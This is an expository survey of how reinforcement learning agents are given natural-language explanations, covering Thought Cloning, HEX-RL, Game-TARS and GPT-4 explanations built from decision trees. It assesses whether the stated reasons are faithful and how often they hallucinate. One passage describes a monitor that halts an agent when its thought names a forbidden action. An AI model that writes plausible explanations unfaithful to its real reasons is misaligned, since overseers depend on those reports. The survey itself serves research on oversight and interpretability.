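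A better test would not require new reference sentences. A program could compare the direction in each sentence with the agent's actual move, then mask the object that the sentence names and check whether the agent would still make that move. Both checks work on skipped frames. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* grades explanations by whether a sentence about Pac-Man names the agent's actual goal, and this method would also be more informative than BLEU.

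*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) presents another way to extend a set of rules. Its method, a successor to Hayes and Shah's, groups similar states and drops rare ones, so some states match no rule. The paper reports the share of such states as a separate measure. For each uncovered state, the program finds the closest existing condition by measuring the distance between the state's numbers and the middle of the range that the condition covers.

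The borrowed condition is at least partly false of the uncovered state, so printing it as a reason would be a mistake. But the program has a record of the borrowing and of how far away the condition is, so it could add a warning or stay silent beyond a certain distance. The Ms. Pac-Man network, by contrast, words its guesses as fluently as its well-supported sentences. Terra and colleagues also tried using three language models to put the data into words, but kept their template because the models left out some of the information.

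### What machine-made sentences avoid and what they cannot add

Wang and colleagues had a good reason not to collect explanations from people. They argued that a network trained on human explanations would learn to guess "how human interpret DRLN" (the deep reinforcement learning network) instead of learning the DRLN's own logic. The Frogger rationales have this weakness. Sentences generated by rules also use consistent wording, contain no transcription errors such as "law" for "log", and take almost no effort to produce once the rules exist. Researchers later used thoughts generated from templates to train an agent that learned to act as well as explain.

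The rules still depended on human judgement, because a group of people decided which objects counted as important and which moves fitted expectations. Their judgement is at least consistent and open to inspection. Anyone who disagrees with a rule can find it and change it, which is much harder with assumptions spread across thousands of players' remarks. But those people also determined which frames entered the training set, so although they kept human interpretation out of the individual sentences, it still influenced which moves were explained.

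The earlier network's explanations also depended less on the agent than the rules' explanations did. The rules used saliency data to write the training sentences, but the network received only the screen, so it would produce the same sentence for two agents with different Q-values if their screens were identical. The Frogger generator had the same problem. Adding saliency maps as an input in 2020 gave the network some information about the particular agent. However, a program has to mask the objects and rerun the agent's network to make these maps for every explanation, so the learned explainer does not avoid that computation.

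Training on these sentences cannot teach the network kinds of reasons that the rules lack. The earlier rules covered Pac-Man's direction, chasing helpful objects and avoiding harmful ones. A player might say that they were luring the ghosts towards an energy pill before eating it, or that they had panicked and turned the wrong way. The network might combine familiar words in a new order, but it has no examples to teach it what luring or panicking looks like. It also learns the rules' mistakes about causes. If the rules attribute a move to the energy pill when it depended on the ghost, a network that imitates them perfectly will do the same.

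## Thought Cloning: an agent trained to state a reason before it acts

Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, built an agent that generates a sentence at every step, which they call a thought, and takes it as input before choosing an action. The Frogger and Ms. Pac-Man explainers could not affect their agents' moves because they described agents that had already finished learning.

Hu and Clune started from behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to output the action an expert took in each situation. The training data show what the expert did but not what they were trying to achieve. Hu and Clune wanted to supply this missing information with demonstrations from people who talk while they act, such as players who narrate their games on YouTube.

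### A thought generator and an action generator

Each demonstration has a mission m, written in English, and a series of steps. Step t consists of an observation o_t, a thought th_t and an action a_t. The agent has two parts. The thought generator predicts the thought from the mission, the observations so far and the earlier thoughts. The action generator predicts the action from the mission, the observations so far and the current thought. Training minimises the sum, over all steps, of this joint loss:

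−α log P(th_t | m, o₁ … o_t, th₁ … th_{t−1}) − log P(a_t | m, o₁ … o_t, th_t)

Each logarithm is 0 if the network gives the expert's thought or action a probability of 1, and the loss grows as that probability falls. Hu and Clune set α to 2, which gives the thought twice the weight of the action. If the network gives the expert's thought a probability of 0.5 and the action 0.8, the loss for that step is 2 × 0.69 + 0.22 = 1.60.

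The loss does not penalize actions chosen without regard to the thought. The action generator also receives the mission and the observations directly, so in principle it could learn to choose good actions from these alone.

At first, Hu and Clune gave the action generator the expert's thoughts throughout training. The agent then often got stuck in tests, where it had to rely on its own thoughts. One agent generated a mistaken thought about picking up a blue box at step 53 and kept to that thought until time ran out at step 2,880. It had practised only with correct thoughts, so it had never learned to recover from a wrong one. When Hu and Clune switched abruptly to the agent's own thoughts partway through training, it began to generate nonsense such as "pickup door door". Reducing the share of expert thoughts gradually from 100% to 0% solved the problem. Hu and Clune diagnosed the fault by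 reading the agent's thoughts, and it would have been much harder to diagnose from the actions alone.

### Where the "human" thoughts came from

No person supplied any of the thoughts in the experiments, although the paper's subtitle is *Learning to Think while Acting by Imitating Human Thinking*. The demonstrations came from BabyAI, a simulated maze of nine rooms containing coloured balls, boxes, keys and doors. The agent sees only a 7 by 7 grid of cells in front of it, and walls and closed doors block its view. A typical mission is "put a key next to the blue ball and pick up the green key".

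BabyAI includes a scripted solver, a program that uses hand-written rules to plan its way through any maze. Hu and Clune wrote further rules to turn the solver's internal state into thoughts in English. When the solver was opening a red door to search behind it, for example, the thought was "open red door to explore". They produced a million demonstrations this way. To imitate the messiness of real recordings, they gave each step a 1% chance of starting a short burst of random actions with a random thought.

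The thoughts are therefore template explanations, faithful to the solver by construction, like the answers of the shopping robot that planned from norms. This makes them much cleaner than the Frogger transcripts. Hu and Clune expect online commentary to include lines like "please subscribe to my channel" and suggest using a language model to filter them out. But a filter for off-topic remarks would not catch a sensible reason that a player made up after acting.

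"Human" in the subtitle thus refers to a plan for future work. The experiments test whether an agent benefits from an accurate record of an expert's subgoals, a much easier case than learning from people's speech.

### Thoughts against actions alone

Hu and Clune tested the agents on 512 new mazes and averaged the results over five training runs:

| Agent | Parameters | Demonstrations | Missions completed |
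|---|---|---|---|
| Thought Cloning | 82.5 million | 1 million, with thoughts | 96.2% |
| Behavioural cloning | 20.6 million | 1 million | 91.2% |
| Larger behavioural cloning network | 83.9 million | 2 million | 92.7% |
| Thought Cloning without the thought loss | 82.5 million | 1 million | 65.5% |

The agent in the last row was trained without the thought term in the loss, and its action generator received the thought generator's raw output. It did far worse than plain behavioural cloning, so it is a weak baseline. The larger network is a stronger baseline because it has about as many parameters as Thought Cloning and was trained on twice as many demonstrations. Thought Cloning's success rate was still 3.5 percentage points higher, which means it failed about half as many missions.

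Thought Cloning's advantage over behavioural cloning grew on unfamiliar tasks. Hu and Clune measured difficulty by the length of the solver's solution and by the mission's complexity. The complexity score adds one point for each object to reach, pick up or open, two for each object to put next to another, and one for each requirement about order. The mission with the key and the blue ball scores 2 + 1 = 3, close to the training average of 2.7. Replacing "and" with "then" raises the score to 4, which Hu and Clune count as unfamiliar. Thought Cloning did significantly better than behavioural cloning at every level of difficulty. It also adapted better after both agents received extra training on the harder tasks, except at a complexity of 4, where both were nearly perfect.

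### Did the thought cause the action?

Hu and Clune defined a Future Action Declaration Score to measure whether the agent acts as its thoughts declare. The score is the share of actions other than navigation, such as picking up an object or opening a door, that the agent declared in a thought beforehand. They describe the scores as near-perfect even on unfamiliar tasks, but present them as a colour map without exact figures.

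The score would be high if the thought caused the action, but also if both parts of the agent had separately learned that a closed red door should be opened. In the second case, the thought would match the action without influencing it, just as a passenger can usually predict that a car will stop at a red light without touching the brake.

Hu and Clune got better evidence from another experiment, in which they replaced the agent's thoughts with the solver's and left the action generator unchanged. The agent then performed almost perfectly even on the hardest tasks, so the thoughts must have influenced its actions over the course of a mission. The agent's design also supports this conclusion, because the two generators have separate weights and the training signal cannot pass backwards through the words. The thought loss can therefore improve the actions only through the words that the action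 generator reads.

This still does not show that a particular thought caused a particular action. To find out, an experimenter could stop the agent in front of the red door, replace its thought "open red door to explore" with one about a blue key, and see whether the agent still opens the door. Researchers have since run similar intervention tests on driving models that write a reason before steering.

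The declaration score also checks only the plan in each thought, not the purpose. In "open red door to explore", the plan is to open the door and the purpose is to explore. If the agent had instead generated "open red door to complete open mission", it would have opened the same door and earned the same score. But the purpose is what answers "Why did you open the door?" Testing it would require looking at what the agent does next, since an agent that opened the door to explore should go on to search the room behind it.

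A safety monitor only needs the agent's thoughts to reliably precede the actions they describe, whether or not they cause them. Hu and Clune wrote a monitor that halts the agent when a thought describes a forbidden action. They tested it with three separate rules: no touching red items, no picking up balls, and no picking up the object named in the mission. It prevented almost all violations without retraining.

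### Explanations as an extra training task

In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) trained agents on explanations that could not direct an action. Their agent enters a room with four objects and earns a reward for choosing the odd one out, such as the only green one. The other features come in pairs, such as two triangles and two pentagons, so the agent has to compare all four objects.

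During training, a program fills in templates to describe objects and explain choices. When the agent is next to an object, the sentence might be "This is a red horizontal-striped triangle in-the-corner". After a choice, it might be "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". The agent's network has a shared memory that feeds several outputs, including one that selects the action and another that learns to predict the sentence. The agent never receives the sentences as input and does not need them after training.

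Predicting the sentences changes what the shared memory contains. The network can only predict "uniquely horizontal-striped" if it has represented the textures and compared them, and the output that selects the action can then use the same information. The gains were large:

| Task | With explanations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, 2D room | 91.3% | 61.9% |
| Odd one out, 3D room | 92.7% | 29.5% |
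| Finding the relevant feature by experiment (hard version) | 90.5% | 24.6% |

Guessing among four objects would succeed 25% of the time. In the third task, only one kind of feature counts in each episode, and the agent has to discover which. In each of three practice trials, it can change the colour, shape or texture of one object. It then gets a final trial worth ten times as much reward.

The content of the sentences mattered, since explanations drawn at random, regardless of the room, gave no benefit. Training the agent to reconstruct the whole image was no substitute for training it to predict explanations, although an image contains far more information than a sentence. Supplying the explanations as input did not help and reduced the benefit of predicting them, perhaps because the network could copy the sentence instead of deriving it from the image.

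In the 3D room, explanations raised the performance of Lampinen and colleagues' agent by 63 percentage points, whereas Thought Cloning improved on ordinary behavioural cloning by 5. But the explanations their agent predicts cannot cause its choices, because nothing connects the explanation output to the action output. A gain in performance therefore shows that the explanations contained something useful to learn from, but even a large gain is no evidence that the agent acts on the reasons it states.

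Training on explanations can, however, change which features an agent acts on. In another experiment, the correct object in every training room had a unique colour, shape and texture, so agents could not tell from the reward which of the three mattered. In the test rooms, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents trained without explanations chose by colour 55% of the time, by shape 24% and by texture 15%. Agents whose training explanations mentioned only texture chose by texture 86% of the time.

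Most explainers fit a reason to an existing policy, but here the training moved the policy towards the reason. Still, in the other 14% of tests the agent did not choose by texture, and its explanation output, trained only to mention texture, would presumably have cited it anyway.

### Reasons drawn from the agent's own knowledge graph

A third design takes its explanations from data that the policy uses. Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu (2021), in *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language*, built HEX-RL, an agent for text adventures such as Zork, in which the player reads descriptions and types commands. Riedl had also worked on the Frogger rationales. HEX-RL explains a command in four steps:

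1. A language model reads the game's text and answers questions such as "What am I carrying?"
2. The program stores the answers as triples, such as ⟨egg, in, forest⟩, in a knowledge graph. The graph has four parts, for objects' attributes, the player's possessions, the objects in the room, and other information such as locations.
3. The policy network assigns attention weights to the facts and combines the weighted facts with the game's text to choose a command.
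4. The program puts the facts with the largest weights into templates, so that ⟨player, has, bottle⟩ becomes "I have bottle".

Across nine games, HEX-RL earned an average of 28.2% of the available points. The best earlier agent in the comparison earned 30.8%, and an agent without a knowledge graph earned 22.6%. Building in the explanations therefore reduced performance only slightly, though none of these agents played well. In Zork, for example, HEX-RL averaged about 30 of the 350 points.

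Forty people compared HEX-RL's explanations with excerpts from the game's text that another attention mechanism had selected. They preferred HEX-RL's explanations for understanding the choice, for confidence in it and for how human they seemed. The excerpts were a weak baseline, since even people who liked them often found them incoherent.

HEX-RL's explanations are more closely tied to the policy than the Frogger rationales, because the facts they cite are inputs to the decision. But an attention weight shows how strongly a fact enters one stage of the network, not whether the agent would have chosen differently without it. HEX-RL adds the weighted facts to a summary that already includes the whole graph and the game's text, so a fact with a small weight can still affect the command. Deleting a fact and rerunning the network would test the fact's influence more directly, as masking an object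 does in Ms. Pac-Man.

The explanations can also be inaccurate if the language model misreads the game. In one example, the agent opens a bottle and its explanation includes "I have bottle", although the game's text places the bottle on a table. If that false fact influenced the policy, the explanation is faithful to the agent's decision but inaccurate about the game.

A true statement may explain very little. When the agent takes a jewelled egg from a nest, the explanation is "egg is interactable", which is also true of the trees. A player would more likely mention what they planned to do with the egg. Peng and colleagues therefore used 300 recorded games to add explanations that refer to later steps. For an earlier step A and a later step B, the program estimates P(A | B), the share of games containing B that also contain A. If the agent took the egg in every game where it opened the egg,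 this share is 1, and the program can give opening the egg as the reason for taking it.

Readers rated these longer explanations significantly better than the step-by-step ones for understanding the agent's actions in light of its goal, and about equal on the other ratings. But the agent may have taken the egg because it takes every object it finds, and the records would look the same either way. The program also uses a language model trained on transcripts of human play to select later steps that a person would be likely to take. This may make the explanations sound more natural, but it favours plausibility over faithfulness.

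### Learning from thoughts that people spoke

Hu and Clune proposed learning from human speech on a large scale. Two years later, *Game-TARS* did this with think-aloud recordings that covered 500 games and totaled 127 billion tokens, the small units into which models divide text and images.

Unlike in the scripted solver's data, many thoughts in these recordings were paired with doing nothing, because some players stopped playing while they spoke. Other remarks were too abstract to determine the next action. The team therefore looked for steps where the model failed to predict the player's action without being given a thought. The model generated candidate thoughts for those steps, and the team kept only those that led the model to the player's action. These generated thoughts fit the players' moves but may not be what the players had in mind.

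*UI-TARS* (2025), which presents an agent that operates computer screens, uses a similar filter and explains why. A model that has already been shown the action may write a thought that merely justifies it, so the thought and the action match only by coincidence. *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025) runs this risk because it recorded what people did on a computer, then showed each action to the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had it reconstruct the thought behind it. Hiding the action prevents the model from writing a thought to justify it, but an agent can still choose the right button for a wrong reason, and the filter would keep that reason.

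People's own speech may still be worth collecting. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, used language models to build models of how people make risky choices. These models predicted new choices significantly better when the data included what people said as well as what they chose, which suggests that speech carries information about a decision that the choice alone does not.

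The timing of the speech also matters. For *Exploring Human-Like Thinking in Search Simulations with Large Language Models* (2025), 31 people voiced their thoughts before each action in a series of web searches. The Frogger players instead spoke after each move, when they already had an action to justify.

Human recordings also contain mistakes and recoveries, which the first version of the Thought Cloning agent needed. In their recordings of puzzle games, Liu and colleagues found 15 wrong conclusions that players had reached about the rules, 11 of which the players later corrected. The researchers analysed these episodes but did not train an agent on them.

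The *Game-TARS* team did test how much its agent gained from generating thoughts. They compared no thoughts, a thought at every step, and thoughts only at important moments:

| When the agent generates thoughts | Minecraft tasks completed | Doom (score) | 2048 (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 55% | 13.2 | 445 |
| At every step | 45% | 7.2 | 986 |
| At important moments | 63% | 11.5 | 924 |

Thoughts more than doubled the score in 2048, a number puzzle that rewards planning, but lowered it in Doom, a fast shooting game. The agent sometimes failed because it generated a false thought that it had already reached a goal, and then stopped too early. Such failures are better evidence that thoughts guide actions than a higher score is, because the wrong action follows from the content of the false thought. The team could confirm this link by correcting the thought and checking whether the agent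 continues.

The comparison varied how often the agent generated thoughts but kept the source of the thoughts it learned from the same, so it cannot show how much the players' speech contributed. Measuring that would require a second agent, trained on the same recordings with the speech removed.

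## Language models that put a computed explanation into words

Thought Cloning works only for agents built to produce thoughts, and most agents output only actions. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* presents a way to explain agents that output only actions, without looking inside them. A program computes which facts bear on an action, as in Hayes and Shah's system, but a language model then writes the explanation freely instead of filling in a template. Nobody has to collect reasons from players or write a grammar, because the language model has already learned English from other text.

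How far people can trust the explanation depends on how much the language model adds. If the model only rewords the facts, the explanation is as valid as the program that supplied them, but if it also chooses among the facts and adds a purpose, part of the explanation is a guess.

### From a policy to a list of rules

The main test is a simulated search-and-rescue mission in which a medic and an engineer move through 20 rooms. Some rooms contain victims or rubble, and rubble may hide a victim. Only the engineer can clear rubble, and only the medic can rescue victims. The agents find out what a room contains when one of them enters it.

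The method explains a move in four steps:

1. A program fits a decision tree to the agent's behaviour. Each branching point in the tree is a yes/no test on the state, and each branch ends in an action.
2. For the move in question, the program follows the tests from the top of the tree down to the action. The tests along the way, with their answers, make up the decision path.
3. A template turns each answer into a short sentence, such as "room (2, 2) contains rubble."
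4. A language model receives these sentences, the action, a description of the game and three worked examples, and writes the explanation.

A tree trained only on recordings of the agent will make small mistakes that lead it into states the recordings don't cover. The program therefore uses the DAgger algorithm, which lets the tree act, records what the agent would have done in the states the tree reaches, and refits the tree with these extra examples. The program has to be able to run the agent in new states, but it doesn't need access to the agent's internal workings.

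In search and rescue, the trees chose the same action as the agent 83% to 100% of the time, depending on the agent's role and strategy. They matched the agent 78% of the time in Pac-Man and 75% in BabyAI, the maze game that Hu and Clune also used. When the tree and the agent disagree, the program gives no explanation, so about a quarter of the moves in BabyAI go unexplained. When they agree, the prompt describes the facts on the tree's path as "directly related to why the agent chose its action". Those facts did lead the tree to its action, but the agent may have chosen the same action for other reasons.

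A language model that follows one of the worked examples in the prompt has to interpret the facts as well as put them into words. In that example, an engineer moves east from room (0, 2), and the path contains 32 sentences. Eighteen only rule out a room as the engineer's or the medic's location, and two report rubble, in rooms (2, 2) and (3, 4). The sample answer, written by a human expert, picks room (2, 2) and suggests that the engineer is going there to clear the rubble. Neither the choice of room nor the purpose is in the path.

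### One move that fits two strategies

The researchers wrote scripts for three kinds of agent. A searcher explores every room before it clears rubble or rescues anyone, a rescuer deals with rubble and victims as soon as it finds them, and a "fixed" agent moves in a set pattern whatever the rooms contain. Because the researchers knew each agent's real strategy, they could check whether an explanation was faithful to it, which is rarely possible with a neural network. But the results may not carry over to neural networks, whose strategies can be much less tidy.

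The hardest states are those in which a searcher and a rescuer make the same move. Suppose an engineer in room (1, 0) moves east to room (2, 0). Room (2, 1), just to the south, contains rubble, and room (3, 0), farther east, is unexplored. The paths below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| | Searcher | Rescuer |
|---|---|---|
| Decision path | Room (1, 1) has been explored. Room (3, 0) has not been explored. | Room (1, 1) doesn't contain rubble. Room (2, 1) contains rubble. |
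| This move | East | East |
| Next move | East, to explore room (3, 0) | South, to clear room (2, 1) |

The state and the move are the same, but the searcher's tree tests whether rooms have been explored, while the rescuer's tree tests for rubble. A language model given the path through the tree can therefore tell the two engineers apart.

The team gave GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, one of three inputs: the path, a sample of the agent's other states and actions, or only the current state and action. An expert then graded 20 explanations of each kind by hand. These are the shares that named the right strategy and the exact room the agent was heading for in ambiguous states:

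| Input to GPT-4 | Searcher: strategy | Searcher: room | Rescuer: strategy | Rescuer: room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision path | 90% | 35% | 90% | 85% |
| Sample of states and actions | 0% | 0% | 60% | 75% |
| Current state and action only | 0% | 0% | 70% | 75% |

Without the path, GPT-4 never recognised a searcher and tended to describe every agent as a rescuer. Its scores for real rescuers therefore overstate its ability to identify them, since its default answer was correct in those cases. The path also helped GPT-4 recognise that the fixed agent was ignoring rubble and victims, which it did in 80% of cases with the path, 5% with the sample and none with the current state alone.

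Any language model could only guess the strategy from the current state alone, because a searcher and a rescuer produce exactly the same input. The best possible answer would have been that both strategies fit. The sample of past moves contained evidence about the strategy, but it was hard to use because the prompt gave the sample as rows of zeros and ones to save space, while the path was in English sentences. The prompt also had room for very few past moves, only five in the first version of the method (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023, *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*).

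The worked examples may have contributed to GPT-4's mistake. In one, which the paper labels as a searcher's, an engineer moves north. The expert, who did not know the agent's strategy, explained that it was probably heading for the closest rubble. Three unexplored rooms lie in the same direction, so the move fits searching equally well. If the label is right, the expert made the same mistake as GPT-4, and the prompt then gave GPT-4 that mistake as an example to follow. However, the path-based prompt had a similar example, and GPT-4 still identified the right strategy in 18 of 20 cases.

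A more serious weakness is that GPT-4 correctly identified the room a searching engineer was heading for only 35% of the time. A path may mention several unexplored rooms without marking the engineer's destination. A sentence such as "The engineer moves east because room (3, 3) is unexplored" can therefore be right about the strategy but wrong about the reason for the move.

Leaving out most of the state can make GPT-4 less accurate. When a searcher was one step from its target, GPT-4 named the right room in 70% of cases when given the path, 95% when given the sample and 90% when given the current state alone. In Pac-Man, a second OpenAI model ranked GPT-4's explanations against the known facts, and the version written from the current state alone ranked as most correct in 40% of cases, compared with 32% for the path-based version.

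The path reduced hallucination. In *Understanding Your Agent*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) found false facts or reasoning in 0% to 15% of path-based explanations, depending on the agent and the situation, and in 12% to 60% of those written from the current state alone. Including the sample of past moves sometimes led to more hallucinations than leaving it out, and for the fixed agent it raised the rate from 30% to 57%. The researchers also found that GPT-4 made more cautious claims when it had less information, which limited false statements but made the explanations less useful.

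The team also had GPT-4 use its own explanations to predict each agent's next move. With the sample, it predicted the fixed agent's move correctly 65% of the time but never gave the right reason. It identified that the agent moved north and south, but not that the agent was ignoring everything in the rooms. A correct prediction therefore doesn't prove that the explanation behind it is right.

### Preference, prediction and unnoticed errors

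Zhang and colleagues ran three studies of how people respond to these explanations. In the first, 32 people each saw ten moves, with GPT-4's path-based explanation next to the bare template, which printed the decision path as a list, and next to a human's explanation. People significantly preferred GPT-4's text to the template, and they did not prefer the human's text to GPT-4's. The second study, with 40 people and 1,106 answers, had the same two results. Its participants also preferred path-based text to text GPT-4 wrote from samples of the agent's behaviour.

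In both studies, participants said only which explanation they found more helpful. In the 2025 study, the 29 participants, mostly university students, also predicted an agent's next move after watching an animation of it. Then they read one explanation, marked anything in it that seemed false, and predicted again.

The results are odds ratios. The odds of a correct prediction are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If 40% of predictions are right with one explanation, the odds are 0.67, and an odds ratio of 4 in favour of another explanation would mean that about 73% are right with that one. People predicted significantly better with path-based text than with no explanation, the template or sample-based text, but the paper gives two conflicting versions of the sizes:

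| Path-based text compared with | Odds ratio in the main text | Odds ratio in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Sample-based text | 14.15 | 18.14 |
| Bare template | 18.14 | 4.01 |
| No explanation | 4.01 | 14.15 |

The difference between the main text and the appendix matters for anyone choosing between templates and free text. If the main text is right, people predicted worse with the template than with no explanation, but if the appendix is right, the template improved their predictions considerably and GPT-4's rewording improved them further.

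The appendix seems more likely to be right. Participants made a prediction without help before every explanation, so there were about four times as many of those predictions as of any other kind. The comparison with no explanation should therefore have the smallest standard error, and the ratio that does is 14.15. That ratio probably includes some benefit from a second try, since the prediction with an explanation always came second. The comparisons between explanations don't have this problem.

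GPT-4's text and the expert's did not differ significantly. In 16 cases, only one of the two led to a correct prediction, and the reported p-value of 0.455 corresponds to a split of 10 to 6. These are too few cases to establish that the two are equally good.

Participants' preferences did not match how well they predicted with each explanation. They preferred the expert's text to the path-based text, although they did not predict significantly better with either. They liked the sample-based text about as much as the path-based text, although they predicted far worse with the sample-based text. In interviews, some said they had noticed that a sample-based explanation did not match the agent's strategy but had still rated it as highly or higher, because it could have been true of some other agent. Such ratings are far too high for someone who wants to understand this particular agent.

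The study is too small to show whether people can reliably detect hallucinations, although the paper concludes that they cannot. The odds that participants marked an explanation as false were 1.62 times as high when it contained a hallucination, which was not a statistically significant difference. The standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.26 to 10, so the true effect could range from people marking accurate explanations as false more often than hallucinated ones to people being quite good at spotting errors.

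Other evidence is mixed. In the 40-person study, about half of the sample-based explanations contained a hallucination, and people liked these no less than the rest. In the 2025 study, real hallucinations made people less favourable to path-based text when it appeared next to the template, but not next to sample-based text or the expert's text.

Some errors would be hard for anyone to catch. The study's tutorial includes an explanation that a medic is going west to rescue a victim, but the medic then walks past the victim. A reader can check on the map that there is a victim in that room, but can learn that the reason was wrong only by watching what the medic does next. By then, a coworker may already have acted on the explanation. The researchers recommend preventing hallucinations instead of relying on readers to notice them.

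The template was also a weak baseline. It produced a list of 32 sentences, 18 of which said where someone wasn't, and this is much worse than what Hayes and Shah's method produces after shortening its rules. An engineer could have removed those 18 sentences and printed only the ones about rubble, victims and unexplored rooms. The studies didn't test such a version, so they cannot separate the benefit of free wording from the benefit of leaving out irrelevant facts. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 and the human tended to mention the same features, while the template often included less helpful ones, which suggests that the choice of facts accounts for much of the difference.

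A language model can also answer questions that no one wrote a template for. In one exchange, a medic goes to explore an unvisited area, and a person asks why the medic did not consider the victim in room (2, 2). GPT-4 answers that the victim is missing from the decision path, so the medic either had no information about the victim or did not take it into account. This is a sensible use of the path, but a fact missing from the tree could still have influenced the agent. In a small study by Zhang and colleagues, ten people spent five minutes with the system for each explanation. They found the conversation helpful when the agent was a searcher, whose moves they had not expected, but not when it was a rescuer.

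### A robot that compares its own runs

With the search-and-rescue prompts, the language model has to work out the agent's purpose. In the system described in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026), it only has to shorten facts that a program prints. The system stores these facts about a robot's experience using an ontology, a formal vocabulary of kinds of things and the relations that can hold between them.

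The robot is an arm with a camera that helps a person inspect a tray of 12 metal cases for computer drives. It leaves a case for the person when its software has low confidence about that case. The researchers recorded 18 runs and measured how long each took, how many inspections it involved, and how many times the software had low confidence. They then used logical rules to compare all 153 pairs of runs and record which run in each pair was faster, which had fewer inspections, which had low confidence fewer times, and which was better.

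The program also classifies each run as typical or atypical. For each property, it sorts the 18 values and finds the narrowest range that contains at least 68% of them, or 13 values. A run is typical only if all three of its values fall within these ranges.

An existing algorithm turns the facts into sentences such as "'Plan X cost' has value '0'." These sentences are true to the stored data but tedious. At the highest level of detail, the average comparison of two runs is almost 1,800 words and would take about 12 minutes to read aloud. The researchers asked gpt-oss:20b, an OpenAI model that runs on a single graphics card, to shorten and simplify these texts without changing their meaning.

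| Level of detail | Words before | Words after | Reading ease before | Reading ease after | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 28 | 19 | 87.0 | 86.3 | 0.71 |
| Medium | 742 | 105 | 67.6 | 80.7 | 0.87 |
| High | 1,789 | 132 | 48.2 | 84.6 | 0.79 |

Reading ease is a standard score based on word and sentence length, and a higher score means easier text. The texts became much shorter and, at the two higher levels, easier to read. The evidence that they kept their meaning, shown in the last column, is much weaker.

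To compute the similarity, a program counts how often each word occurs in each of the two texts, leaving out common words such as "and". If u and v are the two lists of counts, the similarity is u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when both texts use the same words in the same proportions. The sentences "Plan X is cheaper than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is cheaper than Plan X" contain the same words, so they score 1 although they contradict each other. Replacing "faster" with "quicker" lowers the score without changing the meaning. Like BLEU, the measure compares words, so it cannot establish that a statement is true.

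It also cannot distinguish removing repetition from losing facts, which is the distinction that matters when a text shrinks by 93%. Because the system has every fact in its memory, a program could do a better check by extracting the numbers and comparisons from the shortened text and looking each of them up. In the paper's example, the original gives a time, a number of inspections and a cost for each of two runs, and the shortened text keeps all six numbers. When a user asks for an even shorter version, the new text also keeps them but no longer mentions that the second run was atypical.

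The researchers read through the outputs and found one bad failure, in which a 4,876-word text shrank only to 941 words, in a long bulleted list that was harder to read than the original. They have not yet tested the system with users.

The stored facts are also limited to how two runs differed, for example that one took 28.20 units of time and the other 40.35. They don't include the reason the robot was unsure about a particular case, which depends on what its camera software responded to. A language model that puts the facts into its own words can add that reason only by inventing it.

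### Summaries of a whole policy

A language model can also look for patterns in a long record of behaviour without a tree or an ontology to select the facts. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) presents SySLLM, which describes an agent's general strategy instead of explaining one action. A program with hand-written rules describes each observation and action in English, for example by stating that the agent is facing a locked door and moves forward. GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, then summarises these descriptions. For the simpler games, GPT-4 Turbo received 50 whole episodes, compared with the five past moves in the first search-and-rescue prompt. For longer games, it summarised parts of the record and then combined the summaries.

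The researchers had graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning watch two minutes of each agent's behaviour and write their own summaries. On average, SySLLM's summaries covered 84% of the students' points, and the students supported 84% of SySLLM's points, with half credit for partial matches. All of them rejected its point that an agent "frequently checks for walls", which would be hard to establish from the agent's movements.

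Support from experts shows that a summary fits an agent's behaviour, but the summary may still miss the cause. One agent in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, chose every action at random. Its summary describes a poor survival strategy and a failure to learn from past mistakes, and the six points printed in the paper do not mention that the actions were random. This summary received the highest correctness score of the eight, 93%. Its descriptions of failed crafting and lost health were accurate, but the agent had no strategy and no ability to learn, so the summary could have led an engineer to try to improve parts that the agent did not have.

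The team recruited 200 people to compare the summaries with videos of an agent's most important moments, and analysed the answers of 192. Of these, 75.5% preferred the text. But when participants matched an agent's summary or highlights video to one of three new clips, those with the text did not do significantly better than those with the video, though they were significantly more confident about one of the three agents.

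### Explaining from evidence or from memory

A language model's expectations about how an agent ought to behave can shape its explanations, as when GPT-4 described every engineer as a rescuer. Famous games are a further problem because a model's training data may include descriptions of them. The model could then explain a crash by describing how agents usually crash in that game, regardless of what happened this time.

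In 2026, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues tested this in *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?* using Lunar Lander, a game in which an agent has to land a spacecraft between two markers. They gave the last steps of each of 44 failed landings to three language models: OpenAI's GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Meta's much smaller Llama 3.2. They used one prompt that named the game and another in which they removed the name and reversed the order of the numbers describing the spacecraft.

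If a model explained only from the recorded steps, hiding the name should make little difference. When the name was hidden, the explanations by GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 became less correct, while DeepSeek-R1's became more correct. All three models' explanations became more concise and followed the instructions better. A reader with no other way to check the explanations by GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 could therefore miss the added errors, because the text looked as good as before or better.

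The drop in correctness does not prove that these models were reciting memorised explanations, because the name also carries legitimate information. A human expert would understand a series of numbers better after learning that they describe a spacecraft, and would still be explaining this particular crash. The researchers add that a model could have recognised the game from the numbers despite the disguise. GPT-5 graded the explanations, including its own. One of the researchers reviewed all the graded explanations and found the grading mostly reliable. The main result also compares each model with itself, so a bias towards GPT-5's own style matters less than it would in a ranking.

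The explanations scored lower overall when the prompt included the game's full documentation, mostly because they became long-winded and followed the instructions less closely. Only Llama 3.2's explanations became more correct.

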